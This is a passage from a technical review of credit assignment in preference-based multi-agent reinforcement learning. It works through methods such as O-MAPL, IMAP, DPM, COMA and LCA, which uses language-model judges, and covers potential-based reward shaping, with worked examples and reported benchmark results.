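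The exponential weight is the same for every agent in the transition, whether that agent acted well or badly, so the shares can only be recovered by averaging over the recordings. In a one-step version of the push-or-wait example with $\beta = 1$ and a perfectly correct $Q_{tot}$, the result depends on how the agents' actions were paired. If each agent pushed independently half the time, A's contribution scales the weights for both of B's actions equally and cancels out, and B learns to push with probability 0.73. If exactly one agent pushed each time, B's push always occurred alongside A's mistake, so it has weight $e^1$ against $e^2$ for waiting, and B learns to push with probability only 0.27. Some caution is reasonable in an offline method, since the agents never push together in the recordings, but B still learns to favor its worse action.

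The experiments cover 19 StarCraft tasks, with 2,000 labelled pairs each, and three simulated robots in which different agents control different joints, with 1,000 pairs each. One set of labels came from a rule that preferred the recording from the higher-quality dataset, and a second set, for StarCraft only, came from the language model GPT-4o. No labels came from people. The table averages the published StarCraft win rates over the 19 tasks.

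| Method | How it uses the team ranking | Rule labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | imitates the preferred recordings | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Independent learning | each agent treats the team label as its own | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Two-stage learning | fits a reward, then trains on it | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Fixed sum | like O-MAPL, but every agent's weight is 1 | 32.5% | 35.6% |
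| O-MAPL | learns the weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

The largest improvement comes from modeling the ranking as a sum over agents instead of giving each agent the team's label. Learning the weights adds about three more points. The differences on single tasks are uncertain because most of the reported standard deviations are around 20 points. O-MAPL had the highest average return on all three robot tasks, with its clearest lead on Hopper, where it scored 1,114 against 890 for the next best method.

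These results support using the structure to train teams. They are weaker evidence about opposite judgements, because the rule compares whole recordings of different quality and the tests don't separately examine pairs in which one agent did well and another badly.

### From a final score to local advantages

O-MAPL uses its local terms to build $Q_{tot}$, then trains every agent with the same team weight. A later paper by the same researchers, *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025), uses the local terms to train each agent separately. The teams learn while acting in the environment and receive a single score at the end of each episode. The paper's method, IMAP, turns these scores into preferences by ranking the higher-scoring episode above the other. On StarCraft tasks, a small language model, Qwen-4B, can rank the episodes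 instead, using summaries that also describe how the agents behaved.

IMAP fits a linear sum of local values to the rankings, much as O-MAPL does. It then splits the implied reward into local rewards,

$$r_i = q_i - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v_i'], \qquad R = \sum_i w_i r_i + \text{constant},$$

where $v_i'$ is agent $i$'s local value at the next step.

The agents train with a version of MAPPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent has its own policy and a shared critic $V$ estimates the team's future reward. The algorithm makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that things turned out better than the critic expected. Ordinary MAPPO gives all agents the same advantage, based on $R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. IMAP keeps this global advantage for the critic and gives each policy a local one, based on

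$$\delta_i = r_i + \frac{\gamma}{w_i}\big(V(s') - V(s)\big).$$

If agent A's local reward is high and agent B's is low in the same step, their policies can now move in opposite directions. Each agent's local advantage leaves out its teammates' immediate rewards, which are noise for that agent, but keeps the effect of its action on the team's future.

With the definition above, the weighted local advantages don't add up to the global one apart from a constant, contrary to what Bui and colleagues state. Each agent's advantage contains the whole change in team value, so the sum counts that change once per agent. Their more important claim, that the local updates together follow the gradient of the team objective, holds for one-step advantages. Given the state, a teammate's immediate reward doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so leaving that reward out of agent $i$'s advantage changes the noise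 in the update but not its average. This argument fails over several steps because an agent's action can change its teammates' later rewards.

A further theorem shows that with unlimited labels on every possible pair of trajectories, the recovered reward gives each trajectory its true total, up to a constant, so the optimal team policies are the same as under the true reward. The theorem does not show whether the local rewards are right, and its data requirement is much stronger than unilateral coverage.

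On nine tasks from SMACv2, a newer set of StarCraft challenges, IMAP won more often than every baseline. On one task with five units on each side, ordinary MAPPO trained on the final score never won, and a version that first estimated step-by-step rewards by regression won 27% of the time. IMAP won 44% with rankings based on scores and 48% with rankings from the language model.

The paper's own comparison suggests that local advantages have a small effect, although the paper calls them crucial. With ten units on each side, switching from a shared advantage to local ones raised the win rate from 31.7% to 33.6% for one army type, from 36.2% to 38.2% for another and from 26.2% to 27.8% for the third. Each gain is smaller than the standard deviation reported for the version with local advantages. The regression baseline reached 21.4% on the first of these tasks, so IMAP already had most of its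 lead over that baseline with a shared advantage. These results are consistent with the approach in *s$^3$* (2026), which gives every member of a language-model team the same advantage and relies on comparisons between independent team attempts to sort good contributions from bad.

### Reading opposite judgements out of a fitted model

With suitable data, a model of this kind can infer opposite judgements that nobody supplied. Once the regression has recovered $c_A$ and $c_B$, if only A pushes in a segment, it labels that segment right for A and wrong for B. It can do so even if the two contributions cancel and the judge sees a tie, because it has learned the value of each push from other comparisons.

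The learned scores can be used to compare actions of the same agent, but not to compare A with B. If we add 5 to all of A's scores and subtract 5 from all of B's, every team total and predicted ranking stays the same. A positive local score therefore doesn't mean that the agent helped. The useful quantity is the gap between the score of the action it took and the score of another action it could have taken in the same situation. The amount added and subtracted can also vary with the situation, as long as the total doesn't change. A method that trains agents on their local rewards over many steps, as IMAP does, may then teach an agent to seek out situations where its share happens to be large.

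Each agent's share is harder to recover when roles are fixed. Zhang and colleagues point out that in Overcooked, a reward for cooking a dish and a reward for serving it give very similar returns, because a completed order involves both. If one agent always cooks and the other always serves, we cannot tell from the rankings which of them earned the reward, and attention or a mixing network will divide the credit arbitrarily.

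The additive form is itself an assumption. Suppose A holds a door open and B fails to walk through. Holding the door is worth something only if B uses it, but a sum of separate terms gives A roughly the average value of door-holding across B's recorded actions. If B usually walked through, A gets credit this time as well. A person might also give A credit, but the team ranking doesn't show that A deserves it. A network like MAPT can represent the dependence between the two actions, but dividing the joint result into two shares then requires another rule.

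Anyone who controls the data collection can remove much of the ambiguity by replacing one agent's policy at a time and keeping the others fixed, as in the unilateral recordings from Overcooked. This may be impossible with existing recordings, in which case the judge has to supply the missing information. Kou and colleagues do this by adding a label for each agent to the team ranking.

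## What exactly should a judge of one agent compare?

Asking for a separate label for each agent doesn't specify what the judge should compare. Researchers have asked their judges at least four different questions, and the same behaviour can look good under one and bad under another.

| Question | What the judge compares | Do the agents have to be alike? | Labels for five agents and two 50-step segments |
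|---|---|---|---|
| Did this agent's action improve the state? | The states before and after one step | No, unless they share a score function | 500 |
| Did this agent do better in segment A or B? | The same agent in two segments | No | 5 |
| Which of two agents contributed more at this step? | Two agents in the same step | Yes, or at least their contributions need a common scale | 1,000 |
| How well did this agent fill its role? | The agent's behaviour and the demands of its job | No, but each role needs its own standard | 5, if the judge compares segments |

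### One agent at two moments

Lin and colleagues ask the judge whether an action improved the state. The judge looks at one transition from one agent's point of view and ranks the later state above or below the earlier one. Each agent has its own ranking, so a team can include any mixture of agents. To save work, agents of the same type with the same task can share one score function, because anything one of them observes could equally have happened to another.

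A judge who looks only at the states before and after a step compares the result of an action with the past, not with what the agent could have done instead. Suppose a unit under fire retreats and loses 5 points of health, when it would have lost 20 by standing still. Retreating was right, but the team is worse off than before, so the judge will mark the retreat as a mistake. Lin and colleagues partly avoid this by asking whether the action was appropriate for the team, then turning the answer into a ranking of the two states.

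Kou and colleagues and Mu and colleagues compare the same agent in two segments instead. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but sum only that agent's scores. Kou and colleagues compute the scores from the agent's own observations and actions, while Mu and colleagues use the full state and the joint action, because the value of an agent's behaviour depends on its context. With this wider input, a model can learn that heading for the left door is good only when a teammate heads for the right one, but it needs data on more combinations of actions.

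Comparing an agent with itself works for any mixture of teammates, but the two segments should have similar circumstances. An agent may do better in segment A only because its teammates had already removed a danger. Mu and colleagues' convergence proof avoids this problem by comparing segments in which only the agent's own policy has changed. But their practical algorithm draws pairs from recorded play, where the teammates' behaviour and the starting state can also differ.

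### Ranking teammates against each other

*DPM* (Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning; Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) compares agents with each other and is designed for tasks with sparse rewards. It uses one set of preferences to rank whole trajectories, as in ordinary preference-based training, and another to rank the contributions of individual agents. A language model supplies the preferences, which avoids the difficulty of collecting them from people. According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every step of a segment. The algorithm first fits reward functions to the preferences and then trains the agents on those rewards.

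The Bradley–Terry model shows why the two sets of preferences complement each other. If $\rho_{t,i}$ is the score of agent $i$'s action at step $t$, a comparison of agents $i$ and $j$ depends on the difference between their scores,

$$P(i \succ j \text{ at step } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\rho_{t,i} - \rho_{t,j})}},$$

while a comparison of two segments depends on the difference between their totals,

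$$P(\sigma \succ \sigma') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G - G')}}, \qquad G = \sum_t \sum_i \rho_{t,i}.$$

The simplest way to learn from both is to add the two cross-entropy losses, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{team}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{agents}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparisons between agents.

A ranking of teammates is not enough to reveal opposite judgements, as this invented example shows.

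| Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Probability that the judge ranks A above B | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | 0.88 | +4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.88 | −4 |

Agent A comes out ahead equally often whether both agents acted well, both acted badly, or only A acted well. Rankings of whole segments can distinguish the three cases because the team totals differ.

Team rankings have the opposite weakness, because they may not show how the total is divided between A and B. A model trained on both kinds of label can learn the total and the difference, and so work out each agent's share. If the total is 0 and A is 2 points ahead, A's share is +1 and B's is −1. The zero point is still arbitrary, so the signs are meaningful only relative to a chosen standard, such as the agent's usual behaviour.

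Kang and colleagues report that DPM performed significantly better than their baselines on StarCraft tasks. This result supports the combination for training agents when rewards are sparse, but it doesn't show that comparing agents with each other works better than comparing each agent with itself.

### When teammates have different jobs

Mu and colleagues object that comparing agents within a trajectory assumes that they have similar roles and behaviour. They consider such comparisons "either meaningless or misleading" when agents differ in their observations, available actions and goals. They argue this point without testing it.

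Comparing different agents is meaningful if the judge ranks them by their effect on the team's result, which they all share, but the comparison can still be useless for training. Suppose that on a team of exploration robots, a roaming robot's good move adds 5 points to the team's score and its bad move adds 4, while a guard robot's good move adds 1 point and its bad move subtracts 2. A perfectly accurate judge would rank the roaming robot first in all four combinations. The labels would reflect the importance of the two jobs but not whether either robot had chosen well. If the judge's answers instead followed the Bradley–Terry model, the guard would sometimes come first, but in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so learning anything about the robots' choices would take a great many labels.

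Identical agents can have the same problem. If only one of two marines in StarCraft is within range of an enemy, only that one can do damage. The other may be moving into position as well as it can and still rank last. For a fair comparison, the agents need similar opportunities at that moment as well as similar abilities.

A judge can instead assess each agent by what its own role requires. Mu and colleagues suggest that the judge consider how well the agent keeps to its role, works with others and contributes to the team's goal. In one of their test tasks, a speaker knows which landmark is the target but can't move, and a listener has to travel there but learns the target only from the speaker. Scripted rules judge the speaker on naming the right landmark and the listener on travelling precisely to the landmark the speaker named.

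If the speaker names the wrong landmark and the listener goes there, the speaker has done badly and the listener has done well. A judge who asked whether the listener's move improved the state would blame the listener for an error it could not detect. The role-based judgement correctly assigns the blame to the speaker.

Defining an agent's role too narrowly causes other errors. In Mu and colleagues' simulation of a phone production line, each agent sets the processing speed of one stage. Running at full speed looks excellent if the agent's job is to process as many phones as possible, but it uses more energy and may overload the next stage. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) similarly notes that individual rewards often fail to encourage an agent to make sacrifices for the team. The standard for a role therefore has to cover the agent's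 effects on others, so the judge needs to watch more than one agent.

### How many labels does each question need?

By Kou and colleagues' count, comparing every pair of agents at every step requires

$$2T \times \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

labels for each pair of segments, where $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of steps in a segment. Five agents and 50 steps give $2 \times 50 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ labels. Comparing each agent only with itself takes one label per agent, or five in total. For ten agents, the counts are 4,500 and 10. Ranking the states before and after every step takes one label per agent per step, which makes 500 for five agents, and more if the judge answers each question several times.

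Each of Kou and colleagues' datasets has 500 segment pairs. For a team of five, labeling one dataset takes 2,500 comparisons if the judge compares each agent only with itself, and 500,000 if the judge compares every pair of agents at every step. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, so the first method would cost at least about \$2,500 and the second at least about \$500,000. He estimates that a language model's comparison costs at most a cent, which would reduce the totals to at most \$25 and \$5,000. Kou and colleagues add that DPM needs a detailed written description of every environment.

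These figures probably exaggerate the difference in cost. A judge who ranks all five agents settles ten pairs with one answer, so 100 rankings could replace the 1,000 separate comparisons. The larger set of labels also contains more information. Five agents can be ranked in 120 ways, so one ranking can contain as much information as about seven yes-or-no answers. Each ranking also applies to a particular step, whereas a comparison of two whole segments leaves the reward model to infer which steps mattered. Kou and colleagues did not include DPM in their experiments, so their results don't show which kind of label produces better agents for the same money.

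### What if the agent had acted otherwise?

The most direct measure of an agent's effect is its counterfactual contribution, which is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if this agent had acted otherwise. The teammates' actions stay the same in both cases. An early version is the difference reward, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as the team reward minus the reward the team would have received without the agent. Foerster and colleagues describe a version that replaces the agent's action with a default action $c_i$:

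$$D_i = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' actions. The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change in its action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team reward by the same amount. If the team reward is the sum of the agents' contributions, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel.

It is hard to find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A simulator can replay the step with a different action, but it has to do so separately for each agent, and Foerster and colleagues note that such replays are impossible in StarCraft and in the real world. The default action can also be hard to choose, since standing still may be harmless for one unit but disastrous for another that is under fire.

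Foerster and colleagues' method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), estimates the alternatives instead of replaying them. During training, a central critic learns to estimate $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the team's future reward, for each joint action. COMA then compares the agent's action with the average over all the actions that its policy could have chosen:

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')).$$

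In the earlier example, A contributed +2, B contributed −1 and both received the team reward of +1. Suppose A's only other action would have contributed −2 and B's would have contributed +1, and each agent chooses between its two actions with equal probability. For simplicity, suppose also that this is the last step, so $Q$ is just the team reward.

- If B had acted otherwise, the team total would have been 3. The average over B's two actions is $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$, so B's advantage is $1 - 2 = -1$.
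- If A had acted otherwise, the total would have been −3. The average over A's two actions is $(1 - 3)/2 = -1$, so A's advantage is $1 - (-1) = +2$.

COMA derives opposite judgements from a team reward, without anyone judging A or B separately. The numbers depend on the agents' current policies. If B chose its better action 90% of the time, the average would rise to 2.8 and the advantage of its bad action would fall to −1.8.

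The average that COMA subtracts doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and gives one estimate for each action of the agent in question, which keeps the computation manageable. For ten agents with five actions each, the critic needs five outputs instead of almost ten million.

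Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four StarCraft teams. The table compares COMA with a method that uses the same kind of critic but subtracts an ordinary baseline, a single estimate of the state's value, for all agents. The hand-coded rule makes the units advance until they are in range and then attack one enemy at a time.

| Team | Hand-coded rule | Ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
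| 3 marines | 35% | 83% | 87% |
| 5 marines | 66% | 71% | 81% |
| 5 wraiths | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63% | 39% | 47% |

The average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher with COMA than with the ordinary baseline. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for every team except the wraiths, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the only team with two types of unit, COMA did better than the ordinary baseline but worse than the hand-coded rule.

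COMA was designed for teams with a known reward, but we can calculate a counterfactual contribution the same way from a reward model fitted to team preferences. Any constant in the fitted reward appears in both terms and cancels. The calculation depends on the model's prediction for an action the agent did not take, which may be poor if the recordings contain few examples of that action. A human or a language model could answer the counterfactual question directly, but would have to imagine an outcome that never happened.

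Counterfactual contributions also may not add up to the team's result. If two robots press a button that needs only one of them, removing either robot changes nothing, so each contributes zero. If the button needs both, each robot's contribution equals the whole reward. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the total exactly by considering smaller groups within the team.

### Two agents and two switches

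In Lin and colleagues' two-switch task, even correct judgements of individual agents can fail to coordinate them. Two agents must trigger different switches to unlock a door. Suppose they start at equal distances from both switches and both head for the left one. The team earns 1 if they end up at different switches and 0 if they end up at the same switch.

| What the judge assumes about the teammate | A's move left | B's move left | What happens if both agents follow the judgement |
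|---|---|---|---|
| It is going left, as it actually did | wrong | wrong | Both turn right |
| It will make the best reply | right | right | Both keep going left |

A's counterfactual contribution is −1 when judged against B's actual move, because the team would have earned 1 if A had gone right. The same is true of B. But if both agents correct their mistake, they both go to the right switch and are wrong again. Lin and colleagues warn that agents can deadlock this way when each keeps adapting to the other's latest move.

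They therefore tell their judge to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team, which is also meant to stop an agent from learning to make up for a lazy teammate. But in the symmetrical case, the best reply to A's move left is for B to go right, so the judge approves of A's move. It approves of B's move for the same reason, and would have approved equally if either agent had gone right. Each move belongs to a different good plan, so neither judgement shows which agent should turn.

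A small difference between the agents can break the tie. Suppose A is two steps from the left switch and six from the right, while B is three steps from the left and five from the right. If A goes left and B goes right, they finish in five steps. If they swap switches, they take six. A judge who assumes the other agent will make the best reply therefore approves of A moving left and disapproves of B moving left, even though B is closer to the left switch than to the right.

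If the tie is exact, somebody has to choose a plan. A single judge could decide that A should go left and B right, and assess both agents against that plan. Separate judges would have to agree on a plan first or follow a fixed rule, such as sending the lower-numbered agent left.

The agents can also learn to go different ways by trial and error. If B goes left 60% of the time, A does better by going right, and as A goes right more often, B does better by going left. This works only if the agents can learn to behave differently. Two agents that share a policy and can't tell themselves apart both go left with the same probability $p$. If they choose independently, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Foerster and colleagues also train a single policy network for the whole team, but they include an identifier in each agent's observations, so the same network can send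 one agent left and the other right.

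## How does ranking each transition from each agent's own view work?

Lin and colleagues' method, LLM-guided Credit Assignment (LCA), uses a large language model (LLM) to judge whether each agent's action in a transition helped the team. LCA then converts these answers into a separate reward for each agent at every step. It extends a single-agent method that the same group published in 2024 and handles unreliable answers in the same way.

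### From a sparse team reward to a reward for each agent

LCA starts from a team reward that is zero at almost every step.

1. Let the team act at random until it completes the task, and note the few states where the team reward was not zero. A positive reward marks a landmark on the way to the goal, and a negative one marks a state to avoid. A description of these states, in the order in which they occurred, gives the language model the team's goal.
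2. Describe each transition once per agent. In agent $i$'s version, agent $i$ is the "ego" and everybody else is a "teammate". Write $o^i$ for this description of the state before the step and $o'^i$ for the state after it.
3. Ask the language model whether the ego's action was appropriate for the collaboration. A yes ranks $o'^i$ above $o^i$, and a no ranks $o^i$ above $o'^i$.
4. Fit a score function $\sigma^i$ to agent $i$'s rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss.
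5. Pay agent $i$ the change in its score, $r^i = \sigma^i(o'^i) - \sigma^i(o^i)$. If the agent stood still, pay it zero.
6. Train the agents on these rewards with IPPO, which runs PPO, a standard single-agent learning algorithm, separately for each agent.

The first step is for tasks where nobody has written down the goal. It may be slow on hard tasks, since a team that acts at random can take a long time to finish. The random team also may not have passed the landmarks in a sensible order.

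Suppose in one transition agent A walks towards a free switch while agent B walks away from the switch it should trigger. The language model generates four answers for each agent.

| Ego | Correct ranking | Answers for "after is better" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | after above before | 3 of 4 | +1.1 |
| B | before above after | 1 of 4 | −1.1 |

Both rankings concern the same two states, but they don't contradict each other because each is made from a different agent's view. A single ranking of the team would have let the two agents' contributions cancel out. With separate rankings, A's policy becomes more likely to choose the action A took, while B's becomes less likely to choose the action B took.

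### What goes into the prompt

Lin and colleagues (2024) use prompts with four parts: a description of the task and the ranking criteria, a worked example with its reasoning, the two states, and a closing question. In their example for a robot balancing a pole, the question is whether the move from the first state to the second is a good transition. For a team, the prompt also has to cover how the agents depend on each other, and they distinguish two kinds of dependence.

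The first is dependence on a teammate's behaviour. In Lin and colleagues' Two-Switch task, the prompt handles this with an instruction to assume that the teammate will make the best move for the team.

The second is dependence between tasks. In Victim-Rubble, a green agent heals victims and an orange agent clears rubble, some of which blocks the way to a victim. The prompt first explains that the green agent goes to victims it can reach while the orange agent clears the other paths. It then lists which rubble currently blocks which passage, and ends with the ego's role and position. In a sample answer, the language model's conclusion is that the orange agent should next clear the path to a particular chamber so the green agent can rescue the victim there.

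A prompt like this already contains much of the solution. Someone had to work out that the green agent should start with the victims it can reach, and a program has to identify which rubble blocks the only passage. The language model only has to check whether the ego's latest move fits the plan. The experiments therefore show that a language model can turn a good description of teamwork into step-by-step judgements, but they provide less evidence about whether it could have worked out the teamwork alone.

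### One score function for several agents

Agents of the same type with the same task can share a score function. If they also share the rankings, their losses are identical, so a second score function would learn nothing new.

Sharing one function reduces the number of labels needed, and the agents' rewards can still differ because the function receives a different description for each ego. In the example above, a shared function could give A +1.1 and B −1.1. Agents with different jobs need separate functions, as do identical agents with different assignments.

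### Why divided answers give small rewards

The rule that evenly split answers give a reward of zero, from the 2024 work by Lin and colleagues, follows from the Bradley–Terry loss in a few lines. Let $q$ be the fraction of answers that favour "after", and let $\Delta = \sigma(o') - \sigma(o)$ be the difference between the scores. The Bradley–Terry probability of "after" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, and the loss for this pair is

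$$\ell(\Delta) = -q \ln p - (1 - q) \ln (1 - p).$$

Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is $p - q$. Since $p$ rises with $\Delta$, the loss has a single minimum, where $p = q$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = \ln \frac{q}{1 - q}.$$

| Fraction for "after" | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | no finite value |

Lin and colleagues describe the size of the reward as proportional to the confidence, but it grows faster than that near certainty. Raising the confidence from 0.75 to 0.9 adds as much to the reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.75.

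When all the answers agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the gap stops growing only when training ends or the network's smoothness limits it. This always happens when the language model answers once, because $q$ is then 0 or 1 for every pair. Any limit on the gap must then come from similar transitions with different answers. Even with repeated answers, a small sample can make the model look more certain than it is. If the model is completely undecided, two answers all agree 50% of the time, four agree 12.5% of the time, and ten agree 0.2% of the time.

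The formula is exact for an isolated pair. Pairs that share states constrain each other, because the score changes around any loop of states must add up to zero. This can help, since right answers about neighbouring pairs may outweigh a wrong answer about one pair.

If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a single answer gives a reward with the wrong sign in 30% of transitions. With four answers, the majority gives the right sign in 65% of transitions, a tie gives zero in 26%, and the majority gives the wrong sign in 8%. At 80% accuracy, four answers give the right sign in 82% of transitions, zero in 15% and the wrong sign in 3%.

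Collecting more answers does not correct a consistent error. If the language model wrongly prefers "before" in three answers out of four, the good action receives −1.1, and a hundred more answers will only make that figure more precise. If the model makes the same mistake every time, its unanimous answers look like certainty and the penalty is larger.

### Evidence from single agents

The 2024 experiments measured how well four language models ranked 1,000 pairs of consecutive states in three grid worlds with zero, one and two locked doors. Lin and colleagues also tested the score functions fitted to each model's rankings. Each table cell gives the accuracy of the rankings, followed by the accuracy of the fitted scores.

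| Language model | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |
| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |

The fitted scores were more accurate than the rankings in nine of the twelve cases and equally accurate in the other three. One answer per pair from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B was enough for agents to learn quickly and reach the highest returns. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, the agents failed in both worlds with locks.

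Lin and colleagues also compared using the change in score as the reward with the more common practice of using the score itself. The latter rewards an agent for remaining in a high-scoring state, and the size of that reward depends on an arbitrary zero point. The change in score did better in most grid-world tests. When Mixtral answered five times per pair instead of once, the agents learned faster and reached higher returns in all four tasks where the researchers tried this, most clearly in the world with one lock.

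The exception was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward without falling. The prompt asked the language models to compare the robot's speed in the two states. According to Lin and colleagues, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B encouraged the robot to go faster instead of just moving forward, and using the score directly worked better. This looks like a consistent error, which asking the models repeatedly should not fix, but the five-answer test covered only four tasks and did not include Hopper.

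### Three team tasks

Lin and colleagues tested LCA on three tasks.

- In Two-Switch, the two agents start at random positions, and after they unlock the door at least one of them must reach the target behind it. The agents are identical and shared one score function, trained on 4,400 pairs of states.
- Victim-Rubble has one victim behind two pieces of rubble, another victim in the open, and a piece of rubble that blocks nothing. The two agents have different jobs, so each had its own score function, trained on 2,000 pairs.
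- In Pistonball, the five identical pistons shared one score function, trained on 1,000 pairs.

The judges were GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1 and a scripted rule that encoded a person's idea of good play. The larger Llama had 70 billion parameters but ran in a compressed form that made more errors than the full model. All training runs used three random seeds. The next table summarises the results with one answer per pair. "Best return" means the agents reached the highest possible return within the training budget.

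| Judge | Two-Switch | Victim-Rubble | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted rule | best return | best return | best return |
| GPT-4o | best return | best return | slower, some useful policies |
| Llama 3.1 70B, compressed | slower learning | best return | best return |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no useful policy | best return | best return |

The smallest language model failed completely in Two-Switch but did better in Pistonball than GPT-4o, which had trouble with the physics in the prompt. In Victim-Rubble, agents trained on GPT-4o's rankings learned slightly faster than agents trained with the scripted rule. The rule always sent the orange agent to the blocking rubble first, even when the agent was passing a harmless piece it would have to come back for.

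With two answers per pair from the compressed Llama, Two-Switch reached the best return. The second answer made little difference in Pistonball, where one was already enough. Lin and colleagues also took the scripted rankings, flipped some at random, and compared training on one copy with training on four. At 80% accuracy, four copies raised Two-Switch to the best return. At 70%, training on one copy failed, while training on four produced some useful policies. Repetition removes random errors like these flips, so these tests don't show whether it helps with consistent ones.

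The baselines were QMIX, VDN and MAPPO trained on the team reward and, in the two grid worlds, a version of MAPPO with hand-written individual rewards added. LCA learned faster than all of them when its judge was good enough. The learning curves plot the team reward plus the hand-written individual rewards, according to Lin's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*. The MAPPO version with individual rewards trained on this same measure, so the measure did not favour LCA.

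Three things limit the comparison. The training budgets were short (250,000 steps for Two-Switch, 210,000 for Victim-Rubble and 18,000 for Pistonball). QMIX and VDN learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps, so LCA's clearest advantage is speed. The baselines also had no access to the knowledge in LCA's prompts. Finally, the Pistonball baselines had a very sparse reward of 1 for reaching the left edge and −0.1 for every step, without the penalty for a ball rolling right that Lin and colleagues mention elsewhere.

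The scripted rule reached the best return in all three tasks, so a language model was not essential here, although it can save someone from writing a rule. The failures are poor evidence about current language models, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and stronger models have replaced them.

The thesis reports the same runs, so it is not an independent replication. Two other papers cover related rewards for teams. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) appeared in the same month as LCA and also scores states and rewards agents for changes in the score. *ARMS* (2026) automatically generates extra rewards for teams with sparse rewards, and compares them with potential-based rewards and with no extra rewards. Its experiments concern the form of the reward more than the quality of a language-model judge.

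### What potential-based shaping guarantees

LCA's reward resembles potential-based reward shaping, which adds a second reward to the original one to speed up learning. The extra reward comes from a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term leaves a single agent's optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. The extra rewards in an episode of $T$ steps almost all cancel:

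$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. A badly chosen potential can slow the agent's learning, but cannot make a worse policy optimal.

A team has no single optimal policy per agent, because the best action depends on what the others do. The corresponding guarantee is about Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of the shaped game and vice versa, even if each player has a different potential $\Phi_i$. Shaping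 turns a player's value for a joint action into

$$Q_i'(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) - \Phi_i(s).$$

It subtracts the same amount for every joint action, so a player who could not gain by changing its action before still cannot.

Lu and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in every game. In their example, a player can go to the final state directly or through an intermediate state. Suppose the original game gives $\Delta/2$ more for the direct route, while the extra reward gives $\Delta$ more for the detour. The player should go directly in the original game but take the detour in the changed one. A potential-based term adds $-\Phi(s)$ on both routes, so it cannot reverse the choice.

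The guarantee for teams does not ensure a good outcome, because a cooperative game can have bad equilibria. Suppose a task ends with two agents choosing whether to push or wait, and they earn 10 if both push, 1 if both wait and 0 otherwise. Both waiting is an equilibrium, since an agent that pushes alone lowers its reward from 1 to 0. Shaping preserves both equilibria and can lead the agents to either one. According to *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice in Complex, Multi-Agent Systems*, shaping in theory affects only the exploration of the agent that receives it. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that performance can go up or down as a result.

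*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the potential must also depend on the state and not on the other agents' actions. Its counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. If each player also receives the other's reward, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, which may be welcome but changes the game.

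### Does the guarantee cover LCA?

A teammate's move can change the ego's score. In Two-Switch, suppose the judge favours a move from an occupied switch to a free one in three answers out of four. If the two switches are otherwise alike, the fitted score is 1.1 higher when the agents are at different switches than when they are at the same one. When the teammate moves to the ego's switch, the ego's score falls by 1.1 although the ego did nothing. Any score that captures this coordination has to depend on the teammate's position.

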